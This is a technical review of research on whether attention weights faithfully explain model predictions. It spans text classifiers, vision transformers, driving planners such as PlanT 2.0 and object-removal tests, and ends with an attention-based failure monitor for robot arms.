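"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two measures of each word's influence: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in output when the word was left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out changes. With an encoder that processes each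 word separately, the τ with the gradients rose to about 0.65.

They then changed the trained networks' attention weights while keeping the feature vectors fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably reveal the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the output.

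One likely reason is that a BiLSTM can give all the words similar vectors. If every word has the same vector h, then

a₁h + … + aₙh = h

for any weights that sum to one, so the choice of weights makes no difference. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite work by Mohankumar and colleagues that supports this. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the vectors were indeed very similar, and when they trained networks to make them more diverse, erasing highly weighted words changed decisions more easily.

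### Removing the most attended parts first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. For softmax attention, this gives the same weights as rerunning the softmax without the removed parts. They used one dataset of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews sorted by rating.

In networks that assign attention weights to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Several sentences may each have contained enough evidence for the prediction, like the two redundant lane lines.

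Serrano and Smith therefore removed more and more parts until the predicted class changed. They compared removing parts in order of attention weight with removing them in order of the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight. Unlike the weight alone, the gradient reflects how later layers use a part's features. In 10 of the 16 networks whose encoders mixed words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents. The attention order still usually needed fewer removals than a random order, so Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance.

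### The case for the learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights didn't come from any attention layer. Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text, which leaves a lot of freedom, since an average IMDb review has 179 weights and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false ("existence does not entail exclusivity").

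They propose four tests:

1. Fix all the weights to be equal and retrain, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
2. Train the network from several random starts, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Give the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, to see whether they help it.
4. Train a complete second network, an adversary, to make the same predictions with different attention.

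The table gives F1 scores for the first and third tests. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the two medical tasks use hospital records.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
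| Word-by-word, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights help the simpler network on all four tasks, most of all on diabetes. The adversary's weights work much worse on three of the four. This shows that normal training tends to put weight on words that are informative about the task. The results are weaker evidence that the LSTM itself relied on those words, because the test measures how useful they are to a different network.

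The fourth test partly supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries reached an average distance of 0.615 from the original weights, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and still had an F1 score of 0.905. A network can therefore be just as accurate with a very different attention map. On two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, and Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets as unsuitable for the debate. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone looking at a heat map usually doesn't know whether the network needed the attention.

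### Attention or a saliency method

Bastings and Filippova think the debate overlooks a simpler option: developers who want to know which inputs mattered for a prediction can use a saliency method, which is designed for that purpose. Saliency methods usually follow the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe only one point in the computation. A gradient takes only one extra backward pass, so saving compute isn't a strong reason to use attention instead.

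Sensitivity is how fast the output changes with an input, while saliency also depends on the input's value. The simplest saliency method multiplies the gradient by the input, which fails when the output has levelled off. If the output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that, then at x = 2 the gradient is 0 and so is the product. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as 0, to the input. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full output.

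Bastings and Filippova's recommendation makes sense for a developer's purposes, but it doesn't identify a method that works well on images. They don't endorse a particular method, and they acknowledge that some are unreliable. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, three common gradient-based methods ranked pixels worse than chance. Bastings and Filippova also say attention is still worth studying for its role inside the network, or as an aid to people doing a task.

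### What carries over to image models

The finding about mixing carries over best to image models. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one that mixes only nearby words, their word-weighting networks changed decisions after far fewer removals. With no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Kim and Canny's steering network falls between these cases because each cell draws on a large but limited part of the frame. A vision transformer is closer to the BiLSTM because every token can draw on every other token, starting at the first layer.

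A steering network must also have alternative weights that produce the same output, because it has 200 weights to adjust and its output is also a single number, so finding some would prove little. The result for random shuffling may not apply to Kim and Canny's network, because its flattened list gives each location its own multipliers.

The text-classification results probably exaggerate the problem for visual question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary failed to produce different attention on question answering and sentence comparison. Bastings and Filippova also cite evidence that machine translation gets much worse when all attention weights are equal. In these tasks, as in visual question answering, the network has to use one input to select from another.

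A steering angle has no class to flip, so the measure of effect needs a threshold instead, such as the one from random masks.

### Mixing and rescaling in transformers

A vision transformer usually has one extra token, the class token, which doesn't belong to any patch. The classifier reads its answer from this token after the last layer. In each layer, several attention heads run side by side, each with its own weights. Leaving out some scaling steps, one head updates token i like this:

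new zᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

The value vector vⱼ is a transformed copy of token j, and aᵢⱼ is the weight token i gives it. A common attention map shows the class token's weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

By the later layers, a token no longer represents only its own patch. Izadi and colleagues measured how much more patches attend to their own object than to the rest of the image. This difference grows in the early layers and shrinks after the middle ones, as more of the background mixes in.

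The map also leaves out the lengths of the value vectors. Averaging the heads hides these lengths further, because each head has its own values. Each token also carries its old content forward through the zᵢ term, whatever the weights are, and other layers then transform the result.

### Weights that carry information themselves

A network can also use the attention weights themselves to pass information to later layers. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) calls this a combinatorial shortcut. In its example, a text classifier puts its attention on the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The later layers can then get the answer from the position of the attended word, without using its meaning. A two-stage driving network could use the same kind of shortcut by hiding a code in the shape of its mask.

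They tested for it by adding four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every IMDb review. The attention layer computed its weights from the whole review, but it could only put weight on the first five words and these four tokens. Since the tokens are the same in every review, they carry no information about whether the review is positive. Yet when the network summed the weighted vectors, A received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones. In negative reviews, B, C and D together received 93.4%.

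Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze those layers, and then train the attention layer. The second was to weight each training example by P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the correct label and m is the attention pattern. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with a certain attention pattern are positive. A positive review with that pattern then counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times and a negative one 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, so the pattern no longer predicts the label.

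The table shows the percentage of attention on the four meaningless tokens. The recurrent convolutional network (RCNN) uses word order after the attention layer.

| Later layers | Review | Normal training | Random weights first | Reweighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Sum | Negative | 93.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| RCNN | Positive | 17.0 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| RCNN | Negative | 85.2 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

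With the RCNN, reweighting slightly increases the share for positive reviews. But the shares for positive and negative reviews become almost equal, so the total no longer predicts the label.

The group also applied the remedies to a method that selects the pixels an image classifier needs. They measured how often the classifier gave its original answer from those pixels alone. For pictures of pullovers and shirts, this rate rose from 85.3% to 89.4% when starting with random weights and to 95.4% with reweighting. For the handwritten digits 3 and 8, it fell from 94.9% to 66.3% when starting with random weights but rose to 99.8% with reweighting. Bai and colleagues suggest that a few random pixels seldom identify a picture, so the later layers learn little from them.

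In a network like Kim and Canny's, an experimenter could replace all 200 feature vectors with the same average vector and keep the attention weights. If the steering still followed the road, the weights themselves would carry the information.

### Bright patches on empty background

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that the attention maps of many vision transformers have isolated bright spots on plain background. They traced the spots to tokens whose feature vectors have roughly ten times the norm of the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, about 2% of tokens had these large norms. These tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that look like their neighbours.

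To find out what these tokens contain, they trained simple linear models on single tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Normal token | Long token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Model of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The long tokens contain less information about their own patch and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network discards redundant patches and uses their tokens to store global information. A bright spot on the sky may therefore mean that the network relies on the token stored there, even if it doesn't rely on the sky itself. Deleting the token late in the network could have a large effect, while masking the sky's pixels might have almost none, because the network could use another plain patch for storage.

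Their remedy is to add a few trainable tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Networks trained with registers had no unusually long patch tokens, and their maps were smoother. On one dataset, the accuracy of a method that finds objects without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2's features but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP's. The smoother maps aren't necessarily more complete, because the global information may now travel through the registers, which have no place on the image. A map of the patches would then leave that information out.

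Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of this work on more networks. In DINOv2-L, they found bright spots on attention maps where the token vectors were not unusually long, so length can't identify every misleading spot. They also found long tokens in smaller networks, including DeiT-III-S and OpenCLIP-B. They present this as refining the claim that long tokens come with large networks, although Darcet and colleagues had already seen them in medium-sized versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

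Removing the long tokens may not require retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes editing the activations of the neurons that create these tokens in an already trained network.

### From many layers to one map

Researchers have several ways to turn the attention of many layers into a single map. The simplest uses only the last layer, and another adds up the maps of all the layers. Rollout instead tries to trace each token back to the original patches. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, write it as

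R₀ = I, Rₗ₊₁ = (0.5·I + 0.5·Aₗ)·Rₗ

where Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, with one row for each receiving token. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the old content that each token keeps.

Take a network with two layers and two tokens, the tree and the lane line, that reads its output from the tree's token. In the first layer, both tokens give 0.2 to the tree and 0.8 to the lane line. In the second, the tree's token gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the lane line, and the lane line's token gives 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the identity and halving gives these matrices, with rows separated by semicolons:

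Layer 1: [0.6, 0.4; 0.1, 0.9]

Layer 2: [0.9, 0.1; 0.2, 0.8]

Layer 2 × layer 1: [0.55, 0.45; 0.20, 0.80]

The first row of the product is the map. Its first number is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. The methods disagree about which region matters more:

| Method | Tree | Lane line |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the layers, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rollout | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Rollout without the identity | 0.20 | 0.80 |

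None of these maps is correct in general. Rollout assumes that a token's old content and the attended content count equally, and it ignores the values and all the other layers. It also loses detail as the network gets deeper. If the example network repeated its two layers six times, rollout would give 0.31 for the tree and 0.69 for the lane line whichever token the output came from. None of the four maps depends on the output being explained, so a picture of a dog and a cat gets the same map for the answer "dog" as for the answer "cat".

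Gradient-weighted attention addresses this last problem. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, usually sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads. It then combines the layers by summing, as in GradSAM, or with a form of rollout, as in GenAtt. The toy network's output is linear in the weights, so the products are exactly the contributions of the tree and the lane line. In a real network, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the weights.

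### How the maps compare in tests

Mehri and colleagues tested such methods by removing and restoring image tokens rather than painting over patches. Most methods that combined layers with rollout did worse than the best earlier methods for vision transformers. The researchers attribute part of this to multiplying small numbers layer after layer, which can shrink the result almost to zero. This affects some refined versions of rollout but not plain attention rollout, whose rows still sum to one. Summing from the middle layer onwards improved several methods, so results depend on how a method combines layers as well as on what it measures in each layer.

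The 2026 comparison by Izadi and colleagues, in which rollout scored poorly, also included several gradient-based methods. The table compares three of them with rollout, again using insertion minus deletion. T-Attr combines attention with gradients, and IxG+ is a version of gradient times input.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |
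| IxG+ | −5.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 12.9 |
| T-Attr | 14.8 | 22.2 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |

Combining gradients with attention helps a great deal on three of the networks but not at all on DINOv2. Grad-CAM, which doesn't use attention weights, does best of the four methods on every network, though its lead on DeiT3 is small. IxG+ does worse than T-Attr on every network, so choosing a saliency method over attention doesn't guarantee a more faithful map.

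On DeiT3, Rollout also put its brightest point on the labelled object in only 3% of images, compared with 34% for T-Attr and 70% for Grad-CAM. The error margins suggest that this test used only about 128 images, but the differences are far too large to be chance. A network can use the background, so a brightest point there isn't necessarily unfaithful, but it is hard to believe that DeiT3 relied mainly on the background in 97% of the images.

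A random ranking would help in judging the low scores, but the comparison doesn't include one. Mehri and colleagues found that a random order does well on insertion, because vision transformers cope with many missing tokens. The weak results of both rollout and T-Attr on DINOv2 may be related to its bright background spots. Repeating the test on a version of DINOv2 trained with registers would help show whether they are.

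## Checking object attention by removing objects

Removing an object is much simpler when a driving planner receives the scene as a list of objects, because the experimenter can leave one car off the list and rerun the network without having to fill a hole in an image. Most tests of object attention in such planners use PlanT or its successor, PlanT 2.0. Their results seem contradictory at first because they compare attention with different things. Some compare it with what a rule-based driver needs or what people consider important, and only the most recent one compares it with changes in the planner's own output.

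### An expert that sees only one car

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes each nearby vehicle with six numbers: its speed, two coordinates, heading, length and width. It describes the next two segments of the planned route in a similar way. A linear layer turns each set of numbers into a token, and a transformer processes these tokens together with a class token. A small recurrent network then uses the class token's final vector to predict the next four points the car should drive through. PlanT was trained to imitate a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's exact data. On long CARLA routes, its driving score was 81.4, compared with 76.9 for the expert.

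A vehicle's attention score is the sum of the class token's weights on it over all layers and heads. In PlanT, all information about a vehicle must pass through attention weights to reach the output. Only the state of the next traffic light bypasses them. PlanT is therefore a better test subject than Wang and colleagues' network, whose whole-image features also contain information about the cars. But information about one vehicle can still reach the class token through another vehicle's token, in which case it counts toward the wrong vehicle's score.

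Renz and colleagues test the attention scores like this:

1. PlanT processes the current scene without driving, and the vehicle with the highest attention score is selected by the program.
2. The rule-based expert drives, but it can see only that vehicle.
3. They divide the expert's driving score by its usual score, when it checks for collisions with every vehicle.

The expert kept 96.8% of its usual score when it saw only the vehicle chosen using PlanT's attention, and 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. The PlanT paper also tests PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that receives the same objects drawn as an image. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so the test removed one vehicle at a time and chose the one whose removal changed the predicted points most. When the expert saw only that vehicle, it kept 82.8% of its usual score.

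PlanT's attention is good at finding the vehicle the expert needs to avoid. In one example, PlanT attends more to a distant car than to two closer ones that are driving away quickly. But in another, it attends to a car close behind and misses the relevant one.

The test is weaker evidence of what PlanT itself relied on. Suppose PlanT brakes because of a parked van but gives the most attention to a car crossing its path. The expert would avoid the crossing car and score well, even though that car wasn't why PlanT braked. The comparison with PlanCNN also doesn't show that attention is better than removal, because the two methods ran on different planners. Removing vehicles from PlanT's own input would have allowed a direct comparison.

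### Comparing attention with human labels

Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) instead used people's judgements as the reference in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*. They showed 188 licensed drivers short overhead videos of simulated traffic and asked them to mark the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch if they had to take over the driving. At least five people labelled each of the 409 videos. An object counted as important if at least three people marked it and as unimportant if at most one did. The evaluation excluded objects that two people marked.

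Their own method combines two scores. The removal score measures how far the path predicted by LAV, a driving network, moves when a vehicle is removed. The second score measures how soon a collision would follow if a vehicle braked hard, sped up or changed lanes, with sooner collisions scoring higher. A vehicle's importance is the larger of the two scores, after rescaling. For pedestrians, the method uses only distance.

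The table gives average precision, which is 1 if every important object ranks above every unimportant one.

| Ranking method | All objects | Vehicles only |
|---|---|---|
| All objects equally important | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Removal score alone | 0.466 | – |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 | 0.577 |
| Imagined changes of speed or lane alone | 0.621 | – |
| Nearest object first | 0.630 | 0.614 |
| Full method | 0.710 | 0.688 |

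Attention matches people's labels better than the removal score does, but that doesn't make it more faithful. The labels include objects that could become dangerous, such as a car in the next lane that might swerve. Removing that car may have no effect on the current plan, so a removal test would correctly give it a low score. The removal score and the attention also come from different networks, as they did in Renz and colleagues' test.

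Ranking by distance does better than attention here but did far worse in the expert's test. The expert needs one particular vehicle, and the nearest one is often beside or behind the car. On straight roads, people generally consider the vehicles close ahead and close behind important, so distance predicts their labels better. Gupta and colleagues suggest that PlanT does worse than their method because its time horizon is short and it doesn't account for what other drivers might suddenly do.

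One of their failure cases shows how the two goals differ. When they removed a truck, LAV predicted that the car would slow down, which made the truck seem important. They attribute this error to a mistake in LAV's predicted path. As an explanation of LAV, the score may be right, because the truck did influence the prediction, and an engineer would want to know that removing a truck can make the network predict slowing down. But part of the effect could come from how they removed the truck. They delete the laser-scanner points inside its box, which doesn't restore the points behind it that the truck had blocked.

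Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, object to human labels for a similar reason. In one of their scenes, another car stops before a junction to give way. Autoware, an open-source driving system, plans the same path with or without that car. Human annotators still labelled such a car as important, presumably because it could have driven on.

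### Finding the object that made a driver stop

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, removed objects from real driving videos to find the road user that had made a human driver stop or swerve. They trained a network to predict "go" or "stop" from about one second of video, then removed one tracked object at a time. They identified the cause as the object whose removal gave the highest score for "go".

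To remove an object, they mark its pixels as missing and take its features off the network's object list. The network uses partial convolutions, which compute each result from only the remaining pixels. They also trained the network to handle removals. In clips where the driver kept going, they removed a random object and kept the label "go", since the driver would presumably have kept going without it. They couldn't do this for clips where the driver stopped, because they didn't know which object made the driver stop.

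They compared this with rebuilt versions of Wang and colleagues' object attention and Kim and Canny's causal filtering. For causal filtering, they masked detected objects instead of blobs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the chosen box matched the object annotators labelled as the cause, averaged over ten overlap thresholds.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
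|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Object attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Pixel attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removal, normal training | 34.4 | 18.9 | 24.7 | 79.7 |
| Removal, trained with removals | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

The full removal method does best in every situation, but outside congestion, much of its lead depends on the special training. Without that training, removal does slightly worse than object attention for crossing vehicles and pedestrians. A network that wasn't trained with objects removed may respond unpredictably when one is, as the research on masking image classifiers would suggest.

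In congestion, choosing objects by attention is barely better than choosing them at random. A likely reason is the bypass path, which also gives this network averaged features of the whole image. A traffic jam is easy to recognise from those features, so the network can predict "stop" without giving much attention to the car ahead. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Their reference is again the human driver's reason for stopping, which may differ from the network's. The test sets are also small, with 84 samples for crossing pedestrians and 99 for congestion.

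In one example, a group of pedestrians is crossing, and the network gives each of them a high score, as if removing any one person would let the car go. Li and colleagues suspected that the partial convolutions also weaken the features of the people nearby. When they removed one pedestrian at a time by inpainting instead, the scores fell. The lower scores are more accurate, since the driver would still have to stop for the others. But removing one person at a time then fails to identify the group as the reason for stopping. *DROID* (2021), an extended version of this work, redesigned the model of the driver but kept the aim of finding the objects that influence a driver's behaviour.

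### PlanT 2.0 and its shortcuts

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) extended PlanT to harder traffic. Its object list also includes pedestrians, emergency vehicles, traffic lights, stop signs and static objects such as traffic cones. A separate token encodes a map of the road. The planner predicts one set of points that determines the car's speed and another that determines its path. It learned from a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite. On Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, it scored 92.4 and the expert scored 97.0. On much longer routes, which use a different scale, it scored 28.6 and the expert scored 61.6.

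Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the object list given to the planner PlanT 2.0 to find out what it had learned. In training, roadworks were always a warning sign followed by cones. When they removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive into the sign. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it still swerved as if they were in its own lane. It seems to have learned a fixed response to cones without learning where an obstacle has to be to block the road.

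Removal tests are well suited to finding mistakes like this. Removing the cones has a large effect and removing the sign has almost none, so a correct explanation of the planner would highlight the cones. People would probably have labeled the whole obstacle, which would have hidden the shortcut. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often attention weights would reveal the same thing.

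### Removing each object in 80,000 scenes

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) removed each object in turn from PlanT 2.0's input in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They then compared the effects with the same network's attention weights, which the earlier tests had not done. PlanT 2.0 has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each.

They define an object's relevance as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δp / 1.5 m)

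Here Δv is the change in planned speed when the object is missing, and Δp is the average distance between the planned paths with and without it. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. Because R uses the larger value, a slow car counts whether PlanT 2.0 brakes behind it or overtakes it.

The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's output depends slightly on the order of the object list, although that order has no meaning in traffic. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much the plan changed when they changed only the order. In 99% of cases, the speed changed by no more than 2.0 m/s and the path by no more than 1.5 metres.

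They compare three measures of attention: the last layer's weights, the sum over all layers and heads, and rollout. For each object, they add up the attention it receives from the output points that control the car. Two of these points set the speed and 20 set the path.

They then use a cut-off, β, to decide which objects are relevant. They rank the objects by attention and divide each score by the next one down. The first ratio above β marks a gap, and every object above that gap counts as relevant. If no ratio is above β, no object counts as relevant.

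This invented scene has three cars:

| Car | Change in speed | Change in path | R | Attention score | Ratio to the next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 m/s | 0.3 m | 2.0 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.4 | 0.28 | 2.80 |
| C | 0.1 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.1 | 0.10 | – |

Only car A is relevant. With β = 1.1, the first ratio is too small and the second is large enough, so attention flags A and B. Recall, the share of relevant objects that attention flags, is 1. Precision, the share of flagged objects that are relevant, is 0.5.

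The cut-off is unusual because raising β can add objects to the list before emptying it. With β = 1.05, the rule would flag only car A, and precision would be 1. With β = 3, it would flag nothing.

### What attention found and missed

The last layer's weights had the lowest recall and precision at every cut-off. The sum found more of the relevant objects, while rollout flagged fewer irrelevant ones. The table gives results for the sum, which Renz and colleagues also used. Recall is for β = 1.1 and precision for β = 2.0, the settings at which each was highest, so the sum can't reach both values at a single setting.

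| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one flagged object | Precision, two flagged objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, single lane | 98.3% | – | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

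When exactly one object is relevant, attention usually finds it. This fits Renz and colleagues' result, since their expert also needed just one vehicle. The new finding is that attention often gives false alarms on straight roads. When one car there has at least twice the attention of any other, removing it has a clear effect in only about a quarter of scenes. The expert's test couldn't detect these false alarms, because showing the expert an irrelevant car doesn't hurt its performance when no other car matters either.

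Attention seems to favour the car directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 learned this from its expert, which sets its speed according to the vehicle in front. On a single-lane road, that car is the only one likely to matter, which would explain the recall of 98.3%. If the car is already moving at the speed PlanT 2.0 would drive without it, it gets attention but has no effect. In one intersection scene, most of the attention goes to a car ahead that is leaving the junction, while attention misses a car crossing PlanT 2.0's path.

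Some of the low precision may reflect how often any object is relevant. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez leave scenes without a relevant object out of recall, but apparently not out of precision. Suppose only 30% of straight-road scenes contain a relevant object. A method that flags one object in every scene could reach at most 30% precision, even with a perfect ranking. They don't report the actual share, but the ranking might be much better than the precision suggests. The false alarms would still be real, because in the other 70% of scenes the map would show a bright car that has no effect.

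The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects may also be largely due to the cut-off. Suppose two relevant cars have attention scores of 0.30 and 0.25. Their ratio is 1.2, so with β = 1.1 the rule flags only the first car and recall is 50%, even though both cars may rank above everything else. A rule that nearly always flagged only one of the two relevant cars would produce recall close to the reported values. Checking how often the two relevant objects received the most attention would show whether the ranking itself is wrong.

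They also compared how strongly each measure separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones. In scenes where attention correctly identified every relevant object, they divided each object's score by the average score of the objects below the cut-off. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times as large for R as for attention. Part of that gap is built in, because R itself defines which objects are relevant. Also, an object with no effect has an R close to zero, whereas softmax weights never reach zero.

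### How much depends on the design

The noise floors are so high that a car counts as irrelevant even if it makes PlanT 2.0 slow down by 1.9 m/s, or nearly 7 km/h. Some of the cars counted as false alarms for attention may therefore have influenced the planner. A simple way to reduce the noise is to run the planner on many random orders of the list, with and without the object, and compare the averages. If the variations are independent, averaging over 25 orders reduces the noise to about a fifth.

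Some irrelevant objects will pass the test by chance. About 1% of the rearrangements exceed each noise floor. If removing an irrelevant object disturbs the plan about as much as rearranging the list does, up to 2% of irrelevant objects will be counted as relevant. In scenes with ten objects, that is up to one object in every five scenes that attention cannot identify.

The attention score gives the path much more influence than the speed, because 20 of the 22 output points concern the path. Suppose one car gets 0.30 of the attention from each speed point and 0.02 from each path point, for a total of 1.0, while another gets 0.05 from all 22 points, for a total of 1.1. If the first car makes PlanT 2.0 brake, it has high relevance but still ranks below the second. It would be fairer to compare speed with the attention from the speed points, and path with the attention from the path points.

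Removing one object at a time also misses an object if another one has the same effect. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez had pointed this out in the Autoware paper, which they wrote with Urbano Hidalgo. In their example, a car waits to turn left while two others approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the turning car still has to wait for the other. They therefore started with an empty road and added one object at a time. In the PlanT 2.0 study, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez went back to removal without discussing this problem.

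Adding objects has the opposite weakness. In one scene from the PlanT 2.0 study, two slow cars block both lanes of a road. If we assume that PlanT 2.0 would change lanes whenever one was free, the two methods give these answers:

| Scene | Relevant when removed singly | Relevant when added singly |
|---|---|---|
| Two approaching cars, each enough to make the car wait | Neither | Both |
| Two slow cars that together block both lanes | Both | Only the one in the car's own lane |

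Running both tests would take only about twice as much computation. In the first scene, the removal test counts attention on either approaching car as a false alarm, so removing objects one at a time probably makes precision at intersections look somewhat worse than it is.

The results cover one planner in simulated traffic, and only methods that combine raw attention weights. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez left out gradient-weighted attention because it needs an extra backward pass, which makes it less suitable for use while driving. This is an important gap, because gradients made attention maps considerably better on three of four image classifiers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also don't compare attention with a random ranking or with distance, although ranking by distance matched human labels better than PlanT's attention did. The paper names no journal or conference and doesn't mention peer review.

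These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the main result. A higher noise floor or a different cut-off would change the number of false alarms, but is unlikely to account for nearly three quarters of the flagged cars on single-lane roads, where redundancy between cars should be rare. The test shows that attention and effects often disagree, but the conclusion that attention is "correlational rather than causal" is stronger than this evidence supports. The explanation based on the expert's habits still needs its own test, such as retraining PlanT 2.0 on a different expert.

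Researchers have also begun to use object removal to test driving models that explain their decisions in words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports such a test on AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. After an object was removed, the models' written reasoning no longer mentioned it as present, but the planned path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new reasoning described. The explanation can therefore change correctly with the scene and still be a poor guide to what the car will do.

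### Using attention to predict failure

Attention weights can be useful even when they don't explain a model's behavior. If a robot's attention differs between failed and successful attempts, a program can use the difference as a warning, whether or not the attention caused the failure. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for robot arms that follow written instructions, and it works this way.

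The monitor uses gradient-weighted attention over image patches and adds it up within each object's outline. Object o's share is

sₒ = Σₚ aₚ·cₚ,ₒ

where aₚ is the attention on patch p and cₚ,ₒ is the fraction of that patch the object covers. The monitor then groups the shares by the objects' roles in the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", and the shares are 0.30 for the bowl, 0.20 for the plate, 0.15 for the stove, 0.10 for a bottle and 0.05 for the gripper. The monitor records 0.50 for the named objects, 0.15 for the strongest competitor, 0.10 for the remaining objects and 0.05 for the gripper. It takes the square root of each number so that large shares don't dominate. Because the numbers describe roles, the monitor can compare tasks that involve different objects.

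These four numbers change as the robot reaches for one object and then moves it to another. The monitor compares them with the numbers from a successful run, using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that a slow run can match a fast one. It computes one distance that rises if the robot's attention departs from the successful pattern, and another that stays high if it never reaches the end of that pattern. The monitor stops the robot if either distance stays above a threshold for three seconds. It ignores the first two seconds of a run, so the earliest it can stop the robot is at five seconds. Darwish and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, aiming to stop no more than 5% of them.

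They tested four robot policies on ten simulated kitchen tasks, with 13 rewordings of each instruction. Each attempt could last 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
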